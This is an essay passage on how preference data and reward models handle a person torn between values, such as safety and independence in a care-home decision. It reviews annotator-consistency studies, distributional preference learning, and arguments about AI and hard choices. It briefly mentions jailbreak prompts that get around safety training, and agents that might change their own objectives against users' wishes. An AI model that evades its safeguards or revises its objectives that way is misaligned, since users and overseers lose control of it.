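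Two answers from each person still don't show who is torn. A torn person has an even chance of giving the same answer twice, and a one in sixteen chance of giving the same answer five times. Two answers each don't fully describe the population either. A group with 64 torn people, 18 who are sure of one answer and 18 who are sure of the other has the same two parts as the group in the last row, where everyone leans and nobody is sure. The researcher would need more answers from each person to tell these groups apart.

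The calculation also assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on her first. Someone who remembers saying "move" may say it again to seem consistent, which makes torn people look decided. And if her own mother has a fall between the two sessions, a different answer may be a real change of mind.

### What repetition leaves mixed

A p_i of 0.5 doesn't show why a person's answers vary. A daughter who is torn may answer this way, but so may someone who is indifferent or who clicks through the survey without reading it. Another person may take "should she move?" to be about the mother's health on Monday and the mother's rights on Friday, and have a firm answer to each question.

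If people differ in how they read the question but each keeps to one reading, the variance appears in the between-person part instead. Fifty people might answer the question about health and fifty the question about rights, even though all hundred would agree on both if asked each separately. Repeating the question can't reveal this, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out about the word "helpful". One annotator may consistently take it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

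Repeating the question can also miss conflict, because a person can still be conflicted after making a decision. A daughter who has decided to put safety first this winter may say "move" every time, which gives her a p_i of 1, the same as someone who has never thought about independence. The within-person part of the variance therefore measures wavering, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for within-person conflict.

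### Four kinds of annotator response

Ghafouri and colleagues try to separate some of these explanations with a classification that draws on sixty years of survey research and psychology.

| Category | What lies behind the response | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference and answers because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | Ask better questions and interpret with caution |
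| Measurement artifact | The person misread the task or the scale | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, which may still be unsettled | Train on it and apply pluralistic methods |

They applied it to the 44 cases of inconsistent scores in PRISM and found 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artifacts and one genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the artifacts, a chatbot had only repeated the user's words, and the annotator scored the response 47 once and 1 another time. In the case of the unsettled preference, a chatbot had agreed that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, and the annotator scored the response 63 and 85.

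Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases involving greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the four value-laden cases. They take this as a sign that their categories capture something real. This is weak evidence, because they used the content of the cases to classify them. If they couldn't think of any preference someone might have about a greeting, they counted that as a reason to call the scores non-attitudes. They admit that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical behaviour.

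A torn daughter doesn't fit neatly into any of the four categories. "Constructed preference" comes closest because it covers conflicts between legitimate criteria. But the term suggests that she formed her view when asked, and she may have cared about both goods for years. In the mathematical version of the framework, a person either prefers an option, prefers its alternative or has no preference, which leaves no way to represent someone with strong reasons on both sides. If her repeated answers agree only half the time, the framework classifies them as probable non-attitudes.

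The second test used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which US annotators rated the harmfulness of English prompts. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts that the same person had rated. They judged three pairs to be the same request in different words. These pairs provided 281 comparisons from up to 100 annotators, and in 16.7% of the comparisons the two ratings differed by more than 30 points on a scale from 0 to 100. One annotator rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and another version of the request 0.

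Large gaps were much more common for the reactor prompts (24%) than for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives (5%). Perhaps many annotators didn't know enough about reactors to recognise that the requests were equivalent. Wording could also change the answer of someone who is torn, for example if one description of the mother's case mentions her falls first and another begins with her garden. The test shows that wording affects some people's answers, but not which of these people are torn. Also, the *PluriHarms* ratings concern requests, whereas the care-home votes compare two recommendations.

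### What a consistency filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators in *PluriHarms* flips the majority's harm verdict for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by about 13 points. But the 13.19-point figure is the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half. If both halves contribute equally to the overall average, removing the less consistent half would raise that average by only about 6.6 points.

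The flips come from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority verdict. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half of annotators instead of from everyone, and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. They don't explain how the 18.6% figure relates to these counts. Still, the simulation shows that a small panel's verdict can depend on which annotators a developer keeps.

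"Inconsistent" also has a special meaning here, because *PluriHarms* contains no repeated questions. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator, they divided the variance of her ratings within a theme by the variance expected in a random selection of her ratings. A high ratio may mean only that an annotator thinks some privacy requests are much worse than others, not that she contradicted herself. Ghafouri and colleagues expected annotators to make such a distinction between two prompts about a school. On average, annotators rated a question about pupils' personal details at 51 and one about how the school records grades at 28. If both prompts belong to the same theme, making that distinction increases an annotator's variance within it.

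Annotators who were more inconsistent by this measure also gave lower harm ratings on average (correlation -0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency goes with permissiveness. But someone who rates nearly everything in a dangerous theme close to 100 has little room to vary within it, so part of the correlation may come from the scale's upper limit.

A filter based on repeated questions would fit the idea of inconsistency better, and it would be more likely to remove people who are torn. Suppose that in a new group of a hundred people, sixty waver about the mother, each choosing the care home seven times out of ten. Of the other forty, ten are sure she should go to the home and thirty are sure she should stay. If everyone voted once, the home would win by about 52 to 48. If the developer removes everyone who wavers, staying wins by 30 to 10. If the developer keeps them but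 counts each as half a person, staying still wins, by about 39 to 31. If the sixty waver because they can see what the mother would lose either way, the developer has reversed the result by discounting the people who considered both sides.

Ghafouri and colleagues recognise some of this risk, writing that filtering "may discard valid signal along with noise", and they recommend looking at individual cases before excluding anyone. They also think that a person who picks the same option in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. They attribute the scores of 63 and 85 for the insurrection response to "genuine ambivalence", and they say it is an open question whether any such filter leads to better reward models. These cautions are sensible, but they depend on someone being able to recognise ambivalence, which scores don't show. Excluding people who rate "Hi there!" at both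 10 and 100 seems harmless, but a filter that also excluded people who change their minds about the mother would remove some of those who understand her situation best.

### What annotators disagree about

People who judge the same pair of responses may disagree over something that has little to do with values. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets in which most prompts came from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four of its 189 annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each rated by three to five of roughly 1,000 annotators. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers left out pairs where everyone's preference was slight or absent.

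The researchers read 100 of these disagreements from each dataset to develop a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more from each dataset. These are six of the causes, with the share of disagreements in which they found each one. A disagreement can have several causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
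| A request with more than one valid interpretation | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Factual and other errors | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

If one response recommends the care home in two sentences and the other recommends staying in two pages, a 50-50 vote may mean only that half of the annotators like short answers, in which case it would not be evidence of their views on safety and independence.

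Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements result from "individual predilections rather than annotator errors". Their evidence that errors aren't the main cause is stronger than their evidence that individual predilections are. They found plausible reasons for people to differ, and errors played a part in only a minority of cases. But they inferred the causes by reading the responses, and they compared different people's judgments of each pair, not one person's repeated judgments. The data therefore can't show whether someone consistently prefers brevity or only preferred it on that occasion. A person who chose the short answer on a busy morning might choose the long one in the evening.

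### Letting people accept more than one answer

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, had people judge each chatbot response separately instead of picking a winner. Twenty Malaysian participants saw questions on subjects such as religion, language and work, with three responses to each. They marked every response as acceptable or not and wrote a short reason, and they could accept all three or none. Three people judged each of the 107 questions, which gave 321 sets of judgments.

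Three participants judged each of the 107 questions. In 225 of the 321 judgments (70%), the participant accepted more than one response. For 85 questions (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more judges. On these questions, a system that keeps only the most popular response would discard at least one other that most judges accepted. For example, someone asked when Malaysia became independent could reasonably answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

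The 79% is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would have had two or more responses with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they were not judging at random. On a question about the use of Malay in a private company, all three judges accepted a practical answer about corporate life, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and workplace custom.

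This format could tell the care-home populations apart in a single round. If the torn people all accept both recommendations, each recommendation gets a hundred acceptances, compared with fifty in the opposed population. A developer still has to keep each person's answers together, because fifty acceptances for each recommendation could also come from fifty people who accept both and fifty who accept neither.

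A person can accept two answers without being torn between them. Someone who would be content with either response about independence gives up nothing by choosing one. A torn daughter might reject both recommendations, because each ignores something she cares about. The study does show that a forced choice can create the appearance of a single preference because, as Chua and colleagues observe, the data will always contain a winner if participants have to select one. Their sample was too small to show how common this is in Malaysia or anywhere else.

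### Learning a spread of scores

An earlier approach kept the forced choices and changed the reward model. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define hidden context as anything that affects a person's answer but isn't an input to the reward model. They write the value of a response a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. z can represent who is answering, which of several objectives that person has in mind, or random error in their judgment.

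Given enough data, ordinary training with the Bradley-Terry model provably ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer a response to each of the alternatives. The Borda count doesn't measure how much anyone gains or loses. In one example, a chatbot helps school students with university admissions, and most of its users come from richer families. These users slightly prefer answers that don't mention a grant for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, even though the few who need the grant lose a great deal.

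Distributional preference learning gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, the model learns an average score and a variance, and a large variance is a sign that hidden context matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the approach on Anthropic data in which annotators judged some responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained a model on all the data without labelling which objective each judgement used, and it learned to give uncertain scores where the two objectives conflicted. When they then penalised responses with uncertain scores, the model was much less likely to favour responses elicited by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a system's safety training.

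This improved on a single score, but it can't separate the two care-home populations. Suppose z has two equally likely values. Under the first, the home is worth 1 and staying is worth 0, and under the second these are reversed. In the opposed population, z is the identity of the person answering, while in the torn population it is the good she is thinking about when she answers. The model receives the same comparisons from both populations, so it learns the same averages and variances. The developer could infer from a wide spread that something is missing from her data, but not whether it varies within people or between them.

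Zhang and colleagues later improved on the method by training on every annotator's judgment, including ties and the strength of each preference. They measured how well a model identified pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The 2023 method scored 0.549 on MultiPref, and theirs scored 0.615. They interpret the variance as a measure of how users' perspectives differ, but this is an assumption because no annotator judged the same pair twice.

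### What a dataset has to record

A table of winning responses leaves out at least four things needed to tell the two populations apart. The first is a code for each annotator, which can be anonymous. Without it, nobody can see whether two conflicting answers came from the same person.

The second is repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, preferably in a different session, or else with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeated judgments add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also say that reliably estimating one person's consistency takes at least 15 to 20 repeats. Annotators judged an average of 225 examples each in MultiPref and 75 in HelpSteer2, so repeating 5% would give only about 11 and 4 repeats per person. That might be enough to estimate the variance split for the whole group, but a developer who wanted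 to know which individuals are inconsistent would need more.

Annotators also need a way to report indecision. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest options such as "unsure" or "cannot judge", and MultiPref let people declare a tie. Each of these answers can still cover different states of mind. A daughter who would stay undecided even if the home offered a garden room doesn't think the two options are tied, and she may be quite sure of the reasons on both sides. Separate answers for "either would be fine", "I don't know enough" and "both matter and I can't choose" would be more informative, although a reward model would need a rule for learning from them.

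Finally, the dataset should include annotators' reasons for their choices. These can show that an annotator misread the question or cared only about the length of the response. People don't always know why they chose as they did, and writing reasons takes time, so a developer might ask for them only on questions where values are likely to conflict. But of the four, only reasons can reveal a conflict in someone who has made up her mind. A daughter who always answers "move" and never ticks "I can't choose" can't be distinguished from someone who cares only about safety unless she writes, for example, that her mother will miss the garden.

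## Learning from and acting for a person whose values conflict

A note saying that the mother will miss the garden gives a developer more information than a vote does, but a reward model can't record that extra information because it keeps only one number for each response. Flanigan and Si designed their model, which represents a person as having several priorities, to keep it.

Suppose the daughter lets an assistant manage her mother's care. It has to decide whether to book a night carer, whether to disconnect the gas cooker and whether to accept a place in a home. A decision rule gives an answer for every such case, and the assistant tries to learn which rule the daughter wants. In the model, her view of a single case depends on four steps:

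1. Each of her priorities ranks whole rules. Safety favours rules under which her mother comes to little harm, and independence favours rules that leave most decisions to her mother. Each priority has a weight, and the weights add up to 1.
2. To see what a priority implies for one case, she keeps the rest of the rule fixed and changes only the answer to that case. The gap is how much better or worse the rule then does by that priority. No gap can be larger than 1.
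3. She multiplies each gap by the priority's weight. Evidence for the first option goes into one score and evidence for the second goes into another.
4. The sum of the two scores measures how much is at stake, and their difference measures how clearly the evidence favours one side. If the sum is below a first threshold, she is indifferent. If it is above that threshold but the difference is less than a second threshold times the sum, she is in conflict. Otherwise she has a preference.

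Here are three decisions with invented gaps, equal weights of 0.5 and both thresholds at 0.2. A positive gap favours the first option.

| Decision | Safety gap | Independence gap | Score for first option | Score for second option | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care home or her own house | +0.8 | -0.7 | 0.40 | 0.35 | Conflict |
| Sturdier armchair or one she can move herself | +0.05 | -0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 | Indifference |
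| Doormat with slightly more grip or a plain one | +0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | Indifference |

For the care home, the scores add up to 0.75 and differ by 0.05. The difference would have to reach 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 for her to have a preference, so she is in conflict. For the armchairs and the doormats, the sum is 0.05, which is below the first threshold.

A model that kept only the differences would record a difference of 0.05 for the care home and 0 for the armchairs. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these into probabilities of 51% and 50%. It couldn't distinguish the care home from the doormats, because both differences are 0.05. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry and related models are the special case in which both thresholds are zero and what a priority implies for one case never depends on the others.

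With a second threshold of 0.2, the daughter prefers an option only if its score is at least one and a half times the other's. If the garden room shrinks the independence gap to -0.6, the scores are 0.40 and 0.30, and she is still in conflict. If a private flat shrinks it to -0.5, the scores are 0.40 and 0.25, and she prefers the home. The model therefore produces the pattern that the small-improvement test looks for.

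### Whether Berlin could accept the weights

The model still gives safety and independence a weight of 0.5 each, which looks like the common scale that Berlin rejected. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) interprets Berlin as saying that no correct weights exist, however much anyone learns about a person. On that reading, the model is wrong to assign weights at all. But Berlin didn't object to all weighing, since he also thought that some claims weigh more than others in a concrete situation.

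Using equal weights also commits the daughter to less than it seems to, because 0.5 is only the middle of a range. When two equally weighted priorities favor different options, requiring one option's score to be one and a half times the other's is the same as requiring that option to win at every safety weight from 0.4 to 0.6. The earlier example of a daughter whose preferences no single utility function could represent used those same weights. She can be in conflict whenever different weights within the range favor different options.

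Berlin would have had more trouble with the model's assumption that the weights stay the same from case to case, because he thought people never finally settle their priorities. Flanigan and Si test their methods by how closely they recover one true set of weights, so a daughter whose priorities changed with the circumstances would look inconsistent. But Flanigan and Si don't claim that the rule with the highest weighted total is the one the person most prefers, and they doubt that people have precise values for such a large range of rules.

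Keeping the scores separate also preserves a record of what is lost. When the private flat leads the daughter to prefer the home, staying still scores 0.25, whereas a single utility would record only her preference for the home. Berlin could probably accept the model as a rough way to find out where someone is torn, as long as nobody used the midpoint to settle the choice for her.

### Priorities that single comparisons cannot reveal

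Some priorities are about the pattern across several decisions, so questions about one case at a time can miss them completely. Suppose a charity has two free respite weekends, one in May and one in June, and each can go to Marta or to Joan, who are not related. The coordinator is Marta's niece. She gives a weight of 0.9 to both women getting something and 0.1 to helping her own family.

A learner asks her who should have the weekend in May. Equality favours whichever of Marta and Joan isn't getting June, and equally strongly in either case. The question doesn't specify who gets June, so the two possibilities cancel out and only her family feeling, which favours Marta, affects her answer. The same happens when the learner asks about June. The learner concludes that she wants Marta to have both weekends. By her real priorities, that rule scores 0.1, while giving each of them one weekend would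 score 0.95.

More questions of this kind wouldn't help. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels exactly, the answers fit any weight for it from zero to just below one. A priority that cancels only partly can mislead the learner in a different way. If the coordinator cared only that Marta got 55% of the weekends, her answers would lean slightly towards Marta both times, and the learner would again give Marta both weekends, although one each would come closest to what the coordinator wants.

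The daughter might have a priority of this sort too. She may want her mother to get her own way about half the time, no matter which decisions those are. An assistant that asks about the night carer and the cooker separately could learn a lot about the daughter's feelings on each without discovering this.

### Forcing an answer and accepting indecision

Flanigan and Si also simulated people who have to choose even when they are undecided. Each of the 40 simulated people had different weights on five features of a candidate, as in a decision about who should receive a kidney. The learner asked them to compare two candidates at a time, picking the questions it expected to be most informative, and assumed that their answers followed the Bradley-Terry model. Their answers did follow it when they had a preference, but when they were in conflict or indifferent, they chose in one of three other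 ways.

| How an undecided person answers | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows her weightiest priority that clearly favours one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses are measured as shares of the value at stake in the learned rule's choices. They are small on average, so forced answers may be good enough for a system that makes many minor decisions. They are worrying for someone who faces one large decision, because she could get the worst case. The learned weights were also off, by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. When undecided people followed their top priority, the learner gave that priority too much weight in 38 of the 40 runs. A daughter who says "safety" whenever she can't decide would therefore seem to care more about safety than she does.

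Letting people report indecision worked much better. With both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used these reports had an error in the weights of 0.014 after 100 questions, on a scale from 0 to 2. Its error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, roughly as many as a person might patiently answer. After 100 questions, a learner that forced people to answer had an error of 0.16, even though these people followed the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, and one that threw away undecided answers had an error of 0.34. An undecided answer is informative because it shows that the two sides are close in weight, or that neither matters much.

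Letting people answer "conflict" and "indifference" separately hardly sped up learning. The distinction matters more when the system acts for someone. A daughter who is indifferent between armchairs would probably be glad for the system to pick one, but if she is torn between homes, she may want to choose herself.

The simulated people also reported their own state accurately, apart from some random noise. Flanigan and Si point out that real people may say they are undecided to avoid the effort of deciding. The pair have some evidence that people show indecision when they feel it. In interviews from an earlier study of kidney allocation, 18 of 20 participants hesitated, hedged or said the choice was hard in at least one of three comparisons. This is a broad measure, since people also hedge to be polite.

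### The same calculation for a divided public

Flanigan and Si suggest that their model could also represent several people, either through one shared model or through individual models that a developer combines. In the care-home case, the fifty people who favour the home could replace the safety priority, and the other fifty could replace independence. With the same gaps, the scores would again be 0.40 and 0.35, and the model would indicate a conflict, although nobody in that population is torn.

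They still see the task for a group as finding a fair rule, and the task for one person as learning how she wants to reconcile her priorities. They add that seeing which priorities clash would let people in a group consent more directly to a compromise. This is a good reason to keep the tasks apart, because consent matters to the fifty people who would lose under a rule but doesn't apply to one person's competing priorities, such as safety and independence.

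Flanigan and Si propose learning how a person reconciles her priorities by asking her to state them in words. The system would then compare options with her, ask why she answered as she did, and reinterpret her earlier answers whenever a new priority came up. It would keep the resulting model outside the language model so that she could inspect and correct it. If the coordinator had said that both women should get something, the learner could have taken this into account. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that turning such a sentence into a formula can still go wrong. Nobody has yet tested the procedure on people.

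A different approach fills the gaps in a profile with the answers that fit it best. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) had a language model infer the views of a country or political group by choosing answers that were easy to predict from one another. With these inferred answers as examples, a model predicted national opinions on new questions correctly 71.7% of the time, about as often as with real survey answers (71.2%). This makes sense for groups whose views follow a pattern, but it could hide the conflict in a torn person, because the answer that best fits a daughter's concern for safety leaves out the views that conflict with it. The researchers do ask humans about the questions where the model is least certain, but a torn daughter may have no single answer to give.

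### Why a Pareto front does not show that a choice is hard

It is harder for a system that acts by optimising to find out that someone is torn. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents can't identify a hard choice, where neither option is better but the two aren't equally good. Systems with several objectives work in two basic ways, and each fails for a different reason.

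The first is scalarisation, which gives each option a single number, so any two options are either ranked or tied. Planning software for self-driving cars often works like this. Engineers assign weights to safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and the car takes the path with the best total. Wang notes that the engineers tune these weights until the car drives reliably, and nobody claims that the weights are ethically correct.

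The second is to compute a Pareto front and leave its options unranked. This seems more promising, but the front shows only that there is a trade-off, not whether anyone finds it hard. If a home would remove almost all danger and take away only the mother's choice of when to eat breakfast, the daughter's choice is easy, but the home and staying are both on the front because each is better in one respect. Two bowls of fruit, one with three apples and four oranges and the other with one apple and seven oranges, can also both be on the front when a shopper is exactly indifferent between them.

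Uncertainty inside the model doesn't help either, because a system might give two options a 50% probability each when they are equal, when it lacks information or when the choice is hard.

Wang proposes an agent with several reward models that have slightly different weights. The agent prefers an option if every model scores it highest, is indifferent if every model scores the options equally, and faces a hard choice if the models' rankings conflict. Two models with safety weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would give conflicting rankings on the plain home and on the garden room, but the same ranking on the private flat. The idea draws on work by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person's permissible rankings to jurors inside her head.

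This clearly improves on a single reward model and resembles Flanigan and Si's use of separate scores, but it lacks their first threshold. The two models would also rank the armchairs in opposite orders, with gaps of +0.05 and -0.05, so the assistant would report a hard choice. Frequent reports about such small differences would soon annoy the user. The proposal also doesn't specify where the range of weights comes from. If a developer trained the models on different people's answers, differences between the models could reflect disagreement among those people rather than conflict within the daughter's own values.

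Wang doesn't test whether the ensemble would work in practice, and says it would probably be slower and more expensive than a single model. Part of the argument also applies less well to chatbots. A language model can describe a choice as hard and explain the case for each option, but in Wang's view it is playing the role of a decision-maker and has no objectives of its own at stake. This may not matter to a daughter who wants advice, because she needs a system that recognises when the choice is hard for her, even if the system doesn't find it hard itself.

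Wang doubts that developers could train a model to recognise incomparability from human data, because people would first have to learn to tell it from indifference and uncertainty. That is a serious obstacle for a survey of thousands, but an assistant could ask a single user whether the garden room would change her mind, and she could answer without knowing any philosophy. Her answer would rule out a tie fairly well, but not the possibility that one option is better and she doesn't know which.

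### Who resolves the choice

An agent that identified hard choices would still need a way to handle them. Wang defines resolving a hard choice as coming to prefer one option through deliberation, where before there was no preference, so tossing a coin doesn't count. People can reconsider their aims and reorder their priorities, and Sartre's student might have become a different person by doing so. No known technology lets an AI agent revise its objectives in a comparable way. Some systems adjust their own reward functions, but only under higher-level rules that humans designed for human purposes.

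It's not obvious that anyone should want an agent that can change its own objectives. It could change them in ways its users would reject, and its behavior would be harder to explain. Wang weighs these dangers against possible benefits, such as making an agent accountable for its decisions, if agents can be accountable at all, and leaves the question open. The lack of this ability matters little for the daughter, because she is the one who has to change her view, and she can do that without the system changing its objectives.

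Chang's *Human in the Loop!* assumes that machines will increasingly make choices for people, whatever governments do. She argues that to match human values, machines must recognise hard choices, by which she means cases of parity. A machine may toss a coin when it is uncertain or when options can't be compared at all, but the fact that options are on a par never makes a coin toss permissible. In a passage that Wang quotes, she says that a machine facing such options should "halt its processing and await human input".

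Chang gave her reason for this in a talk at Oxford in February 2025. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she said that what people commit themselves to in hard choices shapes the values they have from then on. A machine might correctly predict what a person would commit to, but the prediction doesn't commit the person to that option. If the machine acted on predictions that people never confirmed, its values would drift away from theirs.

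Suppose the assistant predicts that the daughter will commit to keeping her mother at home, so it turns down the place in the care home. Even if it is right about what she would have chosen, she hasn't agreed to fit the handrails or call every evening, and keeping her mother at home depends on someone doing those things. This supports Chang's conclusion even for people who share Elson's doubt that willing can create reasons.

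Wang has several objections. Chang doesn't say whether she means chatbots or systems that act directly, and she overlooks that a chatbot can already say that a choice is hard. She also doesn't explain why AI should have to recognise hard choices when people have long relied on ordinary software that can't. A car that handed every hard choice back to its driver would be useless and dangerous. Finally, Chang defines hard choices by a person's reasons for acting, and Wang thinks no current AI responds to reasons.

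The objection about the car is the strongest, and Chang only partly answers it. She allows that a coin toss can be acceptable for other reasons, such as saving time. That reasoning would also cover the choice between cereal and a doughnut, which Cheng reports as one of Chang's examples of a hard choice. But the care-home decision takes weeks, so stopping to ask adds little delay. The objection about reasons doesn't apply to this case either, because the assistant would be looking for a conflict among the daughter's reasons and wouldn't need reasons of its own.

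### Whether the weighing is only postponed

Spizzirri claims that methods with several objectives "defer commensuration; they do not eliminate it". A system can keep a whole Pareto front while it is only describing the options, but it has to select one when it acts. It can use hidden weights, which bring back the common scale; break the tie arbitrarily, which gives up the claim to follow human values; or ask a human, which doesn't work for a system that makes a great many decisions.

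Spizzirri is right that something has to select an option, but the selection need not come from hidden weights. In the earlier example, options A, B and C had scores of (9, 1), (1, 9) and (4, 4), and no weighted average could put C first. A system that chose C would have used some other rule, or none. Even when weights could explain a single choice, a wide range of them would usually fit. A long series of choices would narrow the range, and Spizzirri has a stronger case there, because the system would behave as if it had a scale whether or not anyone intended one.

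Asking a human is also much more practical in some settings than in others. Spizzirri uses the example of content moderation, where a system has to balance free expression, users' safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. It could not refer millions of posts to a person. The daughter may face only three or four decisions of this size about her mother in a year, so a system could ask her about each one.

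Another objection is that asking people only yields more facts about what they choose, and such facts never settle what is right. This would be a problem if the assistant treated her answer as evidence about the correct balance of safety and independence, but it can instead treat the answer as a decision she is entitled to make. It is then better for her to weigh the two when she faces the case, since that is when Berlin thought people should set their priorities. Spizzirri mainly criticizes systems whose values no longer change after training, and the criticism applies well to an assistant that fixed her priorities once and stopped asking.

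### Testing language models on conflicts between values

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) tests how language models handle 12 pairs of competing values, such as power and universalism. The pairs come from an older version of Schwartz's theory of basic values, which arranges ten values in a circle so that neighbouring values have compatible aims and opposite values conflict. Each pair takes its values from opposite sides of the circle. Self-direction, stimulation and hedonism lie opposite security, conformity and tradition, while power and achievement lie opposite universalism and benevolence.

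This avoids choosing pairs arbitrarily, and it fits the care-home case because security lies opposite self-direction. It fits Sartre's student badly. His devotion to his mother is closest to benevolence, which covers care for the people near him, and his wish to fight for others is closest to universalism. The circle puts these values side by side as compatible, so a test built only from opposite pairs would leave out his conflict. Values that usually support each other can still conflict when a person can't act on both, and he can't both stay with his mother and leave to fight.

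What such tests measure matters as much as which conflicts they include. Wang reviews earlier work on how language models respond to dilemmas and finds that it mostly measures which option or value a model favours. Some studies also look at cases where principles clash, but a clash shows only that a trade-off exists, as a Pareto front does. A model that always favoured security could get a very clear result on a test of priorities and still be of little use to the daughter. A test made for her would check whether the model noticed that she was torn, described both losses fairly and avoided deciding for her.

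### What a torn person needs from a system

The assistant first has to detect the conflict. It can ask the daughter for her reasons, accept "both matter and I can't choose" as an answer, and see whether a small improvement such as the garden room changes her mind. It should also check whether she mainly lacks information, in which case a trial fortnight in the home might settle the question. It shouldn't raise the conflict over a choice of armchair, where little is at stake, or keep reopening a decision she has made after considering both values.

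The assistant then has to say what she would lose with each choice and which parts of either loss someone could reduce. For example, moving to the home would end her mother's walks to the shop, while staying would leave her mother alone at night. The assistant needs to give the same account whichever good she mentions first. In tests by Kim and colleagues, models told to express two opposed values often leaned towards one of them, so developers can't assume that an instruction to be balanced will be enough.

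The choice should stay with her, or go back to her if the assistant has been acting on her behalf. The assistant can still rule out the plain home when the garden room is available at the same price, since both her priorities allow that. If she regards both options as acceptable and asks it to pick, it can do so, as long as it doesn't present its pick as the better one. When there is no time to ask her, for example because her mother has fallen at three in the morning, the assistant needs an instruction that she gave beforehand. She could tell it to put safety first in an emergency without giving safety priority in everything else.

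Finally, the assistant has to remember her commitments. If she turns down the garden room on Monday because she has decided to stand by her mother's independence, an assistant with no record of this might recommend the plain home on Friday as if the question were new. One that remembers could remind her of her reason and ask whether it still holds. She must be able to withdraw the commitment. The assistant should also record whether she made one, because someone who kept her mother at home only to avoid the paperwork hasn't committed to anything.

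The assistant also shouldn't treat the commitment as a general weighting of her values. It could easily infer from Monday's decision that she values independence more than safety, and then apply that to her father's operation or to her mother's care the following year. But she decided only one case, and both goods mattered to her in it. The record should include the reason she gave and the loss she accepted, so that the assistant can still suggest a visit from the night carer even though she chose her mother's independence.
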